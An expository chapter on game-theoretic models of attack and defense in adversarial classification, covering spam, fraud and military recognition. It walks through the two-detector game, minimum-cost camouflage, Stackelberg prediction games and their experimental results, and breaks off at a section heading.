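# Game-theoretic models of attack and defense in adversarial classification

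## Classifiers, attackers and the basic ideas of game theory

Adversarial classification is the study of classifiers that face opponents. A classifier is a rule that takes a description of an object and returns a label. A spam filter labels messages, a bank's fraud detector labels payments, and a military recognition system labels the vehicles in an image as threats or harmless traffic. Some of these objects belong to people who want the wrong label and alter the objects to get it. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, first formally modeled this contest as a game between two players. The defender builds and runs the classifier, and the attacker changes its own data so that the classifier errs.

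### Labels and errors

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) defines a classifier as a function c that maps each possible input v to 0 or 1, where 1 means "attacker" and 0 means anyone else. The input v is a list of features, which are properties a sensor or program can measure, such as an engine's temperature or an online account's number of followers. The simplest classifier uses one feature and one cut-off. For example, a thermal detector might label a vehicle as a threat whenever its engine deck is warmer than 60 degrees.

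Such a rule can raise a false alarm by labeling a harmless object as a threat, such as a tractor that has plowed all morning. It can also miss a threat by labeling it as harmless, such as a tank that has stood cold under trees overnight. Lowering the cut-off to 50 degrees catches more tanks but also flags more tractors. As long as the temperatures of the two groups overlap, no cut-off eliminates both errors, so the defender has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid one miss.

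The defender usually finds its rule by training, in which a computer searches for the rule whose errors on a set of labeled examples do the least harm. The rule carries over to new objects under the assumption that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that every new object comes from the same source as the training examples, with the same odds, and no object depends on another. *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides (Loiseau, 2016), lists spam, malware and fraud detection among the fields where this assumption fails, because people there produce the data in reaction to the learning algorithm.

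The damage can be large even when the classifier tests well. Suppose a detector misses 2 of the 100 vehicles in a test set. Its miss rate on the road will be 2 percent only if the vehicles there resemble the test set. An attacker who works out what the two missed vehicles had in common can try to make every vehicle look like them. The test measured how often the detector failed on old data, which is a poor guide to how often it will fail against an opponent who looks for its blind spots.

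### Drift and reaction

Data can also change without an attacker. Researchers call this concept drift. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) notes that most definitions describe it as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, without distinguishing which part of the process changed. In winter, for example, engines run cooler and the thermal detector misses more of them, so the defender retrains it on winter images. The weather does not change in response to the new cut-off, so the retrained detector keeps working until spring.

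Suppose that crews learn about the thermal detector and hang insulating blankets over their engines. The defender can retrain on pictures of blanketed vehicles, but the crews may then change the blankets. Dalvi and colleagues observed in 2004 that learning methods built for drift do not cover this case, because they allow the source of the data to change over time but not as "a function of the classifier itself". Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) define the distinction formally in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*. In intrinsic drift, the distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y changes over time for outside reasons. In performative drift, the next distribution depends on θ, the model that the defender has deployed. Gower-Winter and colleagues describe malicious users who adapt to a detector as a self-negating loop that forces the defender to retrain constantly.

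The two are hard to tell apart from the data alone, because an ordinary drift detector reacts to both. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore propose an experiment in which the system temporarily ignores its trained model and labels inputs by a fixed checkerboard pattern, then swaps the labels. A statistical test checks whether the inputs become sparser or denser in response. On simulated streams, the method detected performative drift well when the effect was strong and the trial periods were long, but it also reported such drift in 0 to 20 percent of runs that had none. Using it against real attackers would have a serious drawback, because the defender would have to give some inputs labels that it has reason to think are wrong.

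Early spam filters worked until spammers padded their messages with innocent words and broke up suspicious ones with punctuation. The filters' makers adjusted, and the spammers found new tricks. Dalvi and colleagues listed camouflage against aerial surveillance as a similar arms race. *Zebra Trucks*, Chapple's June 2026 report for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, describes Russian military vehicles in Ukraine painted with vivid stripes that may hide them from the recognition software of Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told Chapple that the paint makes the vehicles look unlike the images used to train the classifier, and that any one pattern would work only briefly. In a related case, a US Central Command official confirmed that Russia laid tires on parked bombers to confuse missile seekers that match images, according to The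 War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*.

These cases differ in whether the learning problem would exist without an attacker, which matters for the models. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) separates problems that would, such as image recognition, from problems that exist only because there are attackers, such as spam filtering. Military recognition combines the two, because trucks and tanks look different even without an adversary, but the only likely reason to paint a truck like a zebra is to mislead whoever is trying to identify it.

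### Evasion and poisoning

An attacker can interfere with a classifier during or after training. Evasion means changing an input to the trained classifier so that the classifier mislabels it. Poisoning means tampering with the training, for example by adding doctored examples to the training set. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction.

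Poisoning can work with a small share of the training data. Loiseau cites an attack on the spam filter SpamBayes in which the attacker, controlling 1 percent of the training set, sends spam that contains every word in the filter's vocabulary. The filter then learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks so much legitimate mail that the user switches it off. Loiseau also describes an attack in which attackers added 10 percent extra traffic to a network while a detector was learning what normal traffic looked like. The share of later attacks that escaped detection rose from under 4 percent to 10 percent when the attackers knew nothing about the network, and to 40 percent when they knew its traffic in full.

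Evasion needs no access to the training data, and it can be crude. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. They also describe researchers who reviewed 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had classified with low confidence, and found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used the mathematical optimization common in the research literature.

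The distinction between evasion and poisoning is less clear once the defender retrains, because an altered input that evades the current classifier may become a training example for the next one. That may be why Vassilev and colleagues count the 2004 model of Dalvi and colleagues as evasion, while Dritsoula and colleagues group it with poisoning. The models in the following sections mostly concern evasion, with or without later retraining.

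### A game with two detectors

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. The following invented example is small enough to solve completely. A defender has a thermal detector, A, and a shape detector, B, but can run only one at a time. An attacker wants to drive a vehicle past and can disguise it against A, with insulation, or against B, with panels that break up the outline, but has no time to do both. The table gives the probability that the defender detects the vehicle.

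| | Attacker hides from A | Attacker hides from B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender runs A (thermal) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Defender runs B (shape) | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The defender wants this probability to be high and the attacker wants it to be low. The game is zero-sum because whatever one side gains, the other loses.

A best response is the choice that serves a player best, given what the other player does. If the defender runs the thermal detector, the attacker's best response is to insulate the engine, which lowers the probability of detection to 0.2. The defender then does better with the shape detector, which finds an insulated vehicle with an ordinary outline with probability 0.9. The attacker responds by removing the insulation and breaking up the outline, which lowers the probability of detection to 0.4. But the thermal detector would now find the hot engine with probability 0.9, so the defender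 switches back to it.

So the game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, where each side makes a definite choice of one detector or one disguise. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing only its own. In the draft textbook *Game Theory, Alive*, Karlin and Peres (2015) quickly test for one in pure strategies by looking for a saddle point, an entry that is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column, and the table has none.

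The order of moves then matters a great deal, because the defender catches 40 out of 100 vehicles when it moves first and 90 when it moves second. If the defender has to commit to one detector and the attacker sees the choice, the defender should choose B, which gives it 0.4 after the attacker's reply, compared with 0.2 for A. If the attacker has to commit to a disguise and the defender sees it, the defender picks the detector that the disguise does not cover and gets 0.9 whichever disguise the attacker chose.

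Either side can escape this dependence by randomizing. A mixed strategy is a choice drawn at random with fixed probabilities. Let the defender run A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Its chance of detection is then

- 0.2p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.7p if the attacker hides from A,
- 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p if the attacker hides from B.

The attacker will pick whichever figure is lower. As p rises, 0.9 − 0.7p falls and 0.4 + 0.5p rises, so the defender's worst case is best where the two are equal. This gives 1.2p = 0.5, or p = 5/12, and the chance of detection is then 73/120, or about 0.608, whatever the attacker does. If the attacker hides from A with probability q, the defender's two detectors have detection probabilities of 0.9 − 0.7q and 0.4 + 0.5q. These expressions have the same form, so the attacker can choose q = 5/12 to hold detection to about 0.608 whatever the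 defender does. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

The attacker uses insulation less than half the time, even though it is the more effective disguise and can cut detection to 20 percent, because the defender already avoids the detector that insulation defeats. If the attacker insulated half its vehicles, a defender that always ran the shape detector would find 65 percent of them. A defender that chose between its detectors by tossing a fair coin would make a similar mistake, because the attacker would insulate every vehicle and detection would drop to 55 percent.

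Penalty kicks have the same structure. In an earlier draft of *Game Theory, Alive*, Peres (2011) considers a left-footed kicker who scores with probability 0.8 if both players go left, 0.5 if both go right, and 1 if the goalkeeper guesses wrong. Each player should go left with probability 5/7, and the kicker then scores with probability 6/7.

### Who sees what

That both calculations in the two-detector game end at 0.608 is an instance of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Write A for the table of payoffs, x for the defender's odds and y for the attacker's. For any zero-sum game with two players and finitely many strategies,

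max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy).

On the left side of the equation, the defender chooses its probabilities first and the attacker responds; on the right, the attacker chooses first. Both sides equal the value of the game. With pure strategies, the two sides were 0.4 and 0.9, and randomizing makes them equal.

The equality holds only if the side that moves second cannot see the result of the random draw, though it may know the odds. The defender can publish the fraction 5/12 and lose nothing. But if the attacker can also see which detector is running before it chooses a disguise, it insulates when A is on and breaks up the outline when B is on. Average detection then falls to about 0.317, which is worse than announcing B and staying with it. Similarly, a defender that sees each disguise before it picks a detector gets 0.9 no matter how the attacker randomized.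 Whether the draw stays hidden depends on equipment and procedure, and a drone with a visible sensor pod may well reveal it. Repeated attempts against a defender that randomizes raise a further difficulty.

In a Stackelberg game, one side, the leader, commits first, and the other, the follower, sees the commitment before choosing. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, shows that in a zero-sum game the best probabilities to commit to are the equilibrium probabilities, so the leader neither gains nor loses by announcing them. In other games, commitment can help the leader a good deal. In Conitzer's example, the leader chooses Up or Down and the follower chooses Left or Right. If the follower goes Left, the leader gets 1 from Up and 0 from Down, and if the follower goes Right, 3 from Up and 2 from Down. The follower gets 1 for answering Up with Left or Down with Right, and otherwise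 nothing. Without commitment, the leader always does better with Up, and the follower knows this and goes Left, so the leader gets 1. If the leader can commit to Down, the follower goes Right and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to playing Down just over half the time, the follower still goes Right, and the leader's average approaches 2.5.

Many security problems are not zero-sum, because a false alarm hurts the defender without benefiting the attacker. Loiseau gives a small example in which an attacker decides whether to attack a network and a defender decides whether to monitor it. This game too has no equilibrium in pure strategies. In the mixed equilibrium, the attacker attacks with probability α_f / (α_f + α_c + α_s), where α_f is the defender's loss from monitoring when nobody attacks, α_c is the defender's gain from catching an attack, and α_s is the defender's loss from missing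 one. The attacker's own payoffs do not appear because this probability is the one that makes the defender indifferent between monitoring and not monitoring. Lowering α_f therefore makes attacks rarer at equilibrium.

The two-detector game is easy to solve because it leaves so much out. Its attacker can disguise an attack for free, whereas real disguises take money or time, or make the attack less effective. A more realistic model has to work out how much this protects the defender. The game also gives each side only two options. A classifier that uses just ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 possible inputs and 2 to the power 1,024 possible rules, and Dalvi and colleagues left open whether games of that kind have an equilibrium in general. If they do, the next questions are whether anyone can compute it and whether it requires the defender to randomize. Finally, both players in the game know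 the payoff table and play once. Real attackers and defenders guess at each other's payoffs and capabilities, sometimes wrongly, and adapt over months at different speeds. This raises the questions of whether their strategies settle down or keep cycling, and which side benefits from the delay.

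## What it costs the attacker to change its data

In the two-detector game, a disguise cost the attacker nothing. Dalvi and colleagues built their 2004 model around a manipulation cost for every change to an input, which the attacker compares with what it gains by getting past the classifier. This cost includes lost effectiveness as well as money and time, since a spam message rewritten to look harmless may no longer sell anything.

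### Utilities and prices

An input x consists of features x₁ to xₙ and belongs to one of two classes, malicious (+) or innocent (−). The attacker can turn a malicious x into another input A(x) but cannot touch innocent ones, and the classifier C then labels the result. U_C(label, class) is what the defender gets from each combination of label and true class, and U_A(label, class) is what the attacker gets. Changing an input from x to x′ costs the attacker W(x, x′), the sum of the prices of the individual feature changes. The attacker's expected payoff is

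U_A = Σ P(x, y) [U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))],

where the sum runs over all inputs x and classes y. The defender's payoff has the same form, except that the defender pays for measuring features where the attacker pays for changing them. Measurement can be expensive in fields such as counter-terrorism, but reading a word in an email costs almost nothing, so the spam experiments did not test that part of the model.

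Let ΔU_A be how much more utility the attacker gets when a malicious input passes than when the defender catches it. The attacker alters an input only if the change makes it pass and costs less than ΔU_A.

### The cheapest disguise

The defender starts with naive Bayes, at the time the standard method for spam filters. Naive Bayes treats words as independent of each other within each class, so every word adds a fixed amount to a score:

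log [P(+|x) / P(−|x)] = log [P(+) / P(−)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ|+) / P(xᵢ|−)].

The filter blocks a message when the score exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much the defender loses from each kind of error.

In an invented example, a filter checks for only three words. "Prize" appears in 80 percent of spam and 10 percent of legitimate mail, "seminar" in 10 and 50 percent, and "lunch" in 20 and 40 percent. Half of all mail is spam. The defender loses 10 points for a false alarm, loses 1 for a miss, and gains 1 for a correct label, so the defender should block a message only if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate.

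A message that contains "prize" but not "lunch" or "seminar" has probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.576 among spam and 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03 among legitimate mail, a ratio of 19.2. Its score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 2.95. The filter blocks the message because the threshold is 1.70, so the spammer must lower the score by 1.25. Adding "lunch" lowers it by only 0.98, but adding "seminar" lowers it by 2.20, which is enough. Deleting "prize" would lower it by 3.58 but ruin the sales pitch. If adding a word costs 1, deleting "prize" costs 8 and a delivered message is worth 5, the spammer adds "seminar". Dalvi and colleagues call the cheapest altered input that passes the filter the minimum cost camouflage.

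With thousands of words and unequal costs, the search becomes a form of the knapsack problem, which is to pick the best combination of items that each have a cost and a value. Starting with the change that lowers the score most per unit of cost can fail. Suppose the gap is 10, one change lowers the score by 9 at a cost of 3, and another lowers it by 10 at a cost of 4. An attacker following this rule makes the first change and is still 1 short, although the second would have been enough alone. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

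Dalvi and colleagues get around this by rounding the scores to whole numbers. Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by at least w using only the first i features. Then

F(i, w) = min over x′ᵢ of [F(i − 1, w − gain from x′ᵢ) + Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)],

where keeping the old value has no gain and no cost. A computer can fill in these values one feature at a time, and the work grows with the size of the gap and the number of possible changes instead of the number of combinations. If the attacker can only add words and all words cost the same, it doesn't need the table. It adds the most innocent-looking words first and stops when the message passes.

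### Working back to the original message

The attack changes neither the legitimate mail nor the total amount of spam. It changes only how often spam takes each form. The defender therefore has to replace one quantity, the probability of seeing x′ among spam:

P_A(x′|+) = Σ P(x|+), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′.

This adds up all the original messages that the attacker would have turned into x′, including x′ itself if the attacker would have left it unchanged. The table applies the formula to the three-word filter, for 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages. It omits the 200 spam and 900 legitimate messages without "prize", which pass anyway.

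| Words in the message | Legitimate | Spam before the attack | Spam after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| "prize" | 30 | 576 | 0 |
| "prize", "lunch" | 20 | 144 | 0 |
| "prize", "seminar" | 30 | 64 | 640 |
| all three | 20 | 16 | 160 |

The original filter blocks the first two rows. It catches 720 spam messages before the attack and none afterward. The adversary-aware filter catches 800 by blocking the last two rows, where spam now outnumbers legitimate mail by 21 to 1 and 8 to 1. These 800 include 80 undisguised messages that used to pass and now look like disguised ones. Each filter raises 50 false alarms.

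But the new filter passes every message that contains "prize" without "seminar", because its model predicts that no spammer would send one. A spammer who foresaw this would leave the messages unchanged, and 920 of the 1,000 would get through at no cost.

A real filter has too many possible originals to check one by one. Dalvi and colleagues proved that if x′ is the lowest-cost disguise for some message, it is also the lowest-cost disguise for any message partway between the two. The defender can therefore shorten the search by starting with originals that differ from x′ in a single word. Their probabilities give a lower bound on the sum, and in the experiments this bound was good enough to classify with.

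### The Ling-Spam experiment

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The attacker gained 20 for each spam message that got past the filter. In the simplest scenario, the attacker lost 1 for each added word, so it could add up to 20 words to a message without a net loss. In the second, the loss for each word depended on its length. In the third, the attacker could only replace words with synonyms and lost 1 for each replacement. The table gives the number of missed spam messages with the false-alarm penalty set at 10.

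| What the attacker may do | Plain naive Bayes | Adversary-aware classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | |
| Add words at a fixed price | 481 | 93 |
| Add words priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the attacker could use up to 20 words, it got every spam message past the plain filter. The adversary-aware classifier reduced the misses to the number seen without an attack. It also cut false alarms from 2 to 0 because it stopped flagging legitimate messages that looked like undisguised spam, which the attacker was now unlikely to send. With a penalty of 1,000, the plain filter missed 165 messages without an attack and 481 under attack, while the adversary-aware classifier missed 164 under attack. When the attacker used synonyms, it had fewer ways to disguise its messages, but the defender recovered less of what it had lost.

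These figures show what the defender's reply achieves when every assumption about the attacker is correct. The simulated attacker used exactly the procedure that the defender assumed, with the same costs and gain.

### Good words that swap roles

In a further experiment, the attacker and defender played repeated rounds. In each round, the attacker trained a naive Bayes copy of the defender's latest filter on the labels that filter had assigned, then added words to fool the copy. The defender then worked backward from the altered messages, as before. The adversary-aware classifier beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but the game never reached an equilibrium, and the defender's average utility alternated between two values.

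The alternation comes from the "good" words, the ones that most strongly suggest legitimate mail. Suppose these are "syntax" and "workshop" in the first round. The attacker adds them to its spam, so a filter trained on that round's mail no longer counts them as good. In the second round the attacker uses other words, such as "grammar" and "abstract". "Syntax" and "workshop" disappear from spam while linguists go on using them, so the next filter counts them as good again. The attacker then uses them again in the third round. This attacker looks back only one round, so a two-step cycle is fairly unsurprising.

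In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek tested an attack and the filter's retraining on mail from Hotmail users. When the attacker added good words to spam, a naive Bayes filter blocked 63 to 87 percent less of it, depending on how the attacker chose the words. After retraining on the altered messages, the filter blocked at least as much spam as before the attack. Lowd and Meek did not let the attacker look for new words after the retraining.

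### The one existence theorem

Dalvi and colleagues proved that the game always has a Nash equilibrium in one special case, where changing any input into another either costs the attacker one unit or is impossible. A computer can find an equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of possible inputs. They omitted the proof for lack of space, and the theorem does not establish whether either side has to randomize.

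Even this case is hard to use, because the calculation requires the exact probability of every possible input, and a filter with 54 yes-or-no words has about 18 quadrillion of them. Graded costs make the problem harder. The number of possible classifiers is doubly exponential in the number of features, and the best algorithms known in 2004 for games that are not zero-sum could take time exponential in the number of strategies, so the total time could be triply exponential in the number of features. Dalvi and colleagues also doubted that real opponents play optimally, and standard theory does not cover how to play against one who doesn't. They therefore left open whether equilibria exist in general and what form they take, and concentrated on a single move by each side.

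### Testing the assumptions

The weakest assumption is that the attacker thinks the defender is naive. Without it, the defender in the three-word example catches 80 messages instead of 800. Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic, along with the assumption that the attacker knows the filter completely. They estimated that an attacker without access to a naive Bayes filter must add 112 words to get the median blocked message through, while one who can send the filter about 62,000 test messages must add 29.

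The defender has to know the attacker's gains and costs. Dalvi and colleagues accepted that neither side would know these exactly but thought that each could make a rough guess. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) examined what happens when the guess is wrong in *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*. Their defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's gains, costs and beliefs, and weights each possible original message by the chance that the attacker would have turned it into the one observed. They tested this on 4,601 emails with an attacker who could add one word, and varied the attacker's estimate of its chance of being caught.

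When that estimate was close to what the defender assumed, a filter built on fixed values did about as well as the probabilistic one. As the estimate moved further from the assumption, the fixed-value filter became less accurate, while the probabilistic filter's accuracy stayed above 87 percent throughout. However, a defender lost some accuracy against a predictable attacker if it allowed for much more uncertainty than there was.

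Naveiro and colleagues kept the third assumption, that the attacker has not tampered with the training data. This is reasonable for the first filter if the defender collected the mail before anyone had a reason to interfere. It no longer holds in the repeated game, where the defender trains each new filter on mail that the attacker has altered and the previous filter has labeled.

### Where the prices come from

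Assuming a cost of one unit per word is convenient but unrealistic. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) tried to estimate the attacker's costs in dollars. They note that researchers largely abandoned cost models after discovering that tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier, and instead limited the distance between the altered input and the original. Distance makes little sense for a payment record. There is no clear way to measure how far an iPhone is from an Android phone, but switching from one to the other has a price. For a set of card transactions, Kireev and colleagues assumed that an attacker would pay $0.10 to fake the type of device, $0.20 for a new email domain and about $20 for another payment card on a darknet market. The attacker could then get nearly all the test transactions past an undefended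 neural network, at an average profit of $125.

They then trained classifiers on examples altered within an assumed budget. This worked when the attacker spent no more than the defender expected, but when the defender prepared for a budget of 10 and the attacker had 1,000, the attacker made a high profit. The defender does not need to know the exact prices, as long as its estimates are not too high. It can also drop every feature that the attacker can change. That lowered accuracy only from 77.5 to 77.3 percent in detecting Twitter bots, but from 68.0 to 55.6 percent in predicting loan defaults, where guessing gives about 50 percent.

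One feature that is easy to change can undo the protection of several that are hard to change. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) computed the least effort needed to disguise phishing sites from four types of classifier. They scored a change as 1 if it takes up to a day and 4 if it takes weeks, such as building up web traffic. The median total was 2 for all four classifiers, and 82 to 96 percent of the changes involved just three features. When they kept only eight features, most of them hard to fake, the median was still 2, because one of the eight was the site's security certificate, which anyone can get free.

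Allagan and colleagues conclude that no classifier can raise this floor unless the defender changes the features or their prices. Their proof shows only that if a given share of sites can get past a classifier with one change at the minimum price, at least that share has an evasion cost no higher than that price. The result would not apply to a classifier that learned to ignore the certificate, though in practice ignoring it amounts to removing the feature.

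The cost of changing data also falls over time. The 2004 synonym scenario limited the spammer to swapping single words, but Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, used the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite whole messages for about 0.17 cents each. They first removed most of the headers (the technical lines that record a message's origin and route) from a collection of spam, then kept only the messages that the filter SpamAssassin still blocked. After rewriting, 73.7 percent of these messages passed, whereas replacing suspicious words from a fixed list got none through. The sample had only 137 messages because 91 percent of the spam had already passed once the headers were removed. With the original headers in place, only 9.4 percent of the rewritten messages passed.

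## When the defender commits first and the attacker replies

The adversary-aware filter of Dalvi and colleagues worked well only against an attacker who assumed the defender was naive. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, dropped that assumption. In their Stackelberg prediction game, the defender moves first, choosing the filter that will do best once the attacker has seen it and responded. Real spammers can come close to seeing a filter by sending test messages and checking which ones get through.

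### The two cost functions

The filter gives each message x a score w · x, where w is a list of weights, one per feature. A positive score means spam. The defender has n old messages with labels yᵢ, which are +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and expects the attacker to turn each message xᵢ into some xᵢ′. Each side tries to keep its own cost low:

- defender's cost = Σ dᵢ ℓ_D(w · xᵢ′, yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²
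- attacker's cost = Σ aᵢ ℓ_A(w · xᵢ′, yᵢ) + (ρ/2n) Σ ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖²

The loss functions ℓ_D and ℓ_A turn a score into a penalty. The factors dᵢ and aᵢ let some messages count more than others. The term containing ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights, discourages the defender from fitting the old messages too closely. The attacker's last term penalizes manipulation. Doubling a change quadruples this penalty, and ρ sets its overall scale.

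The "attacker" here stands for everyone who sends mail, including honest senders. The game is not zero-sum, because neither side wants the filter to block legitimate messages.

The defender's task is to

minimize, over w, the defender's cost at (w, X′), where X′ minimizes the attacker's cost for that w.

If several replies are equally good for the attacker, the defender prepares for the one that hurts it most.

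These two-level problems are hard because the defender has to solve the attacker's whole problem to evaluate each candidate filter. They are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear. Limits on what a message can look like cause much of the difficulty because they can make the attacker's best reply change abruptly when the defender changes a weight slightly. The general methods available in 2011 could handle only small problems and sometimes failed to reach even a locally optimal solution.

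### One unknown per message

Brückner and Scheffer's theorem removes the inner problem under two conditions. The attacker must be able to move a message to any point in the feature space, and its loss ℓ_A must be smooth and convex, which means that its slope never decreases as the score rises. The attacker's cost then has a single lowest point for each message, where the derivative is zero:

aᵢ ℓ_A′(w · xᵢ′, yᵢ) w + (ρ/n)(xᵢ′ − xᵢ) = 0.

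Here ℓ_A′ is the slope of the attacker's loss. The equation implies that the change xᵢ′ − xᵢ is a multiple of w, which makes sense because moving along w alters the score fastest for a given distance. So xᵢ′ = xᵢ + τᵢw, and the only unknown is the number τᵢ:

τᵢ = −(naᵢ/ρ) ℓ_A′(w · xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ).

An email may have hundreds of thousands of features, but the attacker's reply for each email reduces to one equation in one unknown, τᵢ. The defender minimizes its objective over w and all the τᵢ together, with these equations as constraints. This problem is usually not convex, so a standard solver may return a filter that is better than similar filters but not the best overall.

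The equation is easiest to solve for a linear loss, ℓ_A(z) = z, whose slope is always 1. With equal weights aᵢ = 1/n, τᵢ is −1/ρ, so every message moves by −w/ρ and its score falls by ‖w‖²/ρ. If w = (2, 1) and ρ = 10, then ‖w‖² = 5, so each message moves by (−0.2, −0.1) and its score falls by 0.5. A message that scored 0.3 now scores −0.2 and gets through. Leaving out the common factor 1/n, the attacker gains 0.5 and incurs a penalty of 0.25. Moving the messages twice as far would bring a gain of 1 and a penalty of 1, which is no better than leaving them unchanged.

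### Familiar classifiers as special cases

A support vector machine (SVM) is a standard classifier that is trained to give spam a score of at least 1 and legitimate mail a score of at most −1. Its penalty, the hinge loss, grows with the amount by which a message misses its target. A defender that uses this loss and expects every score to drop by κ = ‖w‖²/ρ has to raise the targets to 1 + κ for spam and −1 + κ for legitimate mail, or 1.5 and −0.5 in the example. This rule is an existing method, the SVM with uneven margins. As ρ grows, κ shrinks toward zero and the rule approaches the ordinary SVM.

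The linear attacker wastes a lot of effort on changes that don't affect whether a message passes. It lowers the score of a message at −3, which would pass anyway, and of a message at 4, which is still blocked at 3.5. The attacker in Dalvi and colleagues' model would leave both alone. Brückner and Scheffer's logistic version uses the loss log(1 + eᶻ), which is nearly flat for low scores, so the attacker gains little by changing messages that already pass. With the same w and ρ, the message at −3 drops by only about 0.02, while the one at 4 still drops by 0.49. The message at 0.3 falls to about 0.04 and is still narrowly blocked.

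In the worst-case version, the attacker's loss is the negative of the defender's. The theorem does not apply here, because the two losses cannot both be convex unless they are linear. But the defender can ignore the attacker's motives and prepare for the most harmful change allowed to each message. With the hinge loss, this approach gives another existing method, the SVM for invariances.

### Tests on later spam

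Brückner and Scheffer used four collections of email: 169,612 messages from an email provider, 128,117 from mailing lists and a spam trap, 108,178 from private mail and newsletters, and 75,496 from the TREC 2007 spam benchmark. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the oldest 4,000, and repeated this 20 times. They then tested the filters on the remaining messages, split by date into 20 periods per collection, which gave 80 comparisons between any two methods. They scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of blocked messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the logistic game did significantly better or worse than another method.

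| Compared with | Logistic game better | Logistic game worse |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SVM | 69 | 6 |
| Logistic regression | 57 | 5 |
| Worst-case game | 48 | 9 |
| SVM for invariances | 30 | 18 |
| Linear game | 23 | 10 |
| Nash model | 16 | 14 |

In the Nash model, both sides choose without seeing the other's choice. It did about as well as the logistic game, with no significant difference in 50 of their 80 comparisons. Most of the improvement over a plain SVM therefore seems to come from expecting the data to shift, and little of it from the order of moves. The worst-case game beat the plain SVM in 50 comparisons and lost in 8, but it did clearly worse than the models with a more moderate opponent.

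The TREC messages cover only about three months, and most methods performed similarly on them, probably because the spam had hardly changed. On the email provider's messages, the advantage of the game models also shrank as the training set grew, while the extra computing time they needed increased.

These spammers wrote their messages before the filters existed. The results are good evidence that the game predicts how spam changes over several years, but they don't measure how well the filters would work against someone who had studied them.

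Brückner and Scheffer also checked whether the simulated attacker behaved plausibly. At ρ = 4, it added 14.6 words to the average spam message and deleted 17.6, but made only about three changes to the average legitimate message. At ρ = 64, it made no changes to legitimate mail and still changed about 16 words per spam message. This pattern is plausible because few legitimate senders write with spam filters in mind, although newsletter writers sometimes do.

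### Many attackers and interchangeable words

A message either contains a word or doesn't, so a spammer can't shift its features by fractional amounts such as (−0.2, −0.1). *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) presents a version of the game for yes-or-no features. Each spam message in the training data has its own attacker, who would prefer to send it unchanged. The attacker uses a limited number of test messages to look for the lowest-cost variant that passes the filter. If it finds none within its cost budget, it sends the original.

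Li and Vorobeychik also changed the attacker's cost function. If every changed feature costs 1, replacing "money" with "cash" costs 2, because the attacker deletes one word and adds another. Their model groups words that have the same use and assigns no cost to swaps within a group. Replacing "clearance" with a misspelling such as "claerance" also has no cost.

This matters because defenders often drop less informative words to keep a filter simple. If a filter checks for "money" but ignores "cash", the attacker can evade it by swapping one for the other. In tests with four types of classifier, Li and Vorobeychik found that the best number of features tended to be higher under attack. A simple remedy is to replace each word with its group, so that the filter checks for "money or cash". On a collection of Enron emails, this often beat the linear and logistic games of 2011, but it did relatively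 poorly on Ling-Spam.

To compute the defender's commitment, Li and Vorobeychik's main method starts with a random list of disguised messages and finds the best linear filter against it. It then works out how each attacker would reply to that filter, adds any new disguises to the list and finds a new filter, repeating these steps until the list stops growing. To keep the problem manageable, they sorted the attackers into 100 clusters and used one representative for each. The resulting filters made fewer errors than a plain SVM and the 2011 games on all three data sets. However, the comparison favored their filters because the test attackers followed the procedure assumed in their method, while the 2011 filters were designed for a different opponent.

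The method is also slow. A follow-up paper, *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018), reported that the method could handle only dozens of features. A simpler procedure, which repeatedly retrains an ordinary classifier on the messages that evade it, handled thousands and performed nearly as well.

### Faster solutions for squared losses

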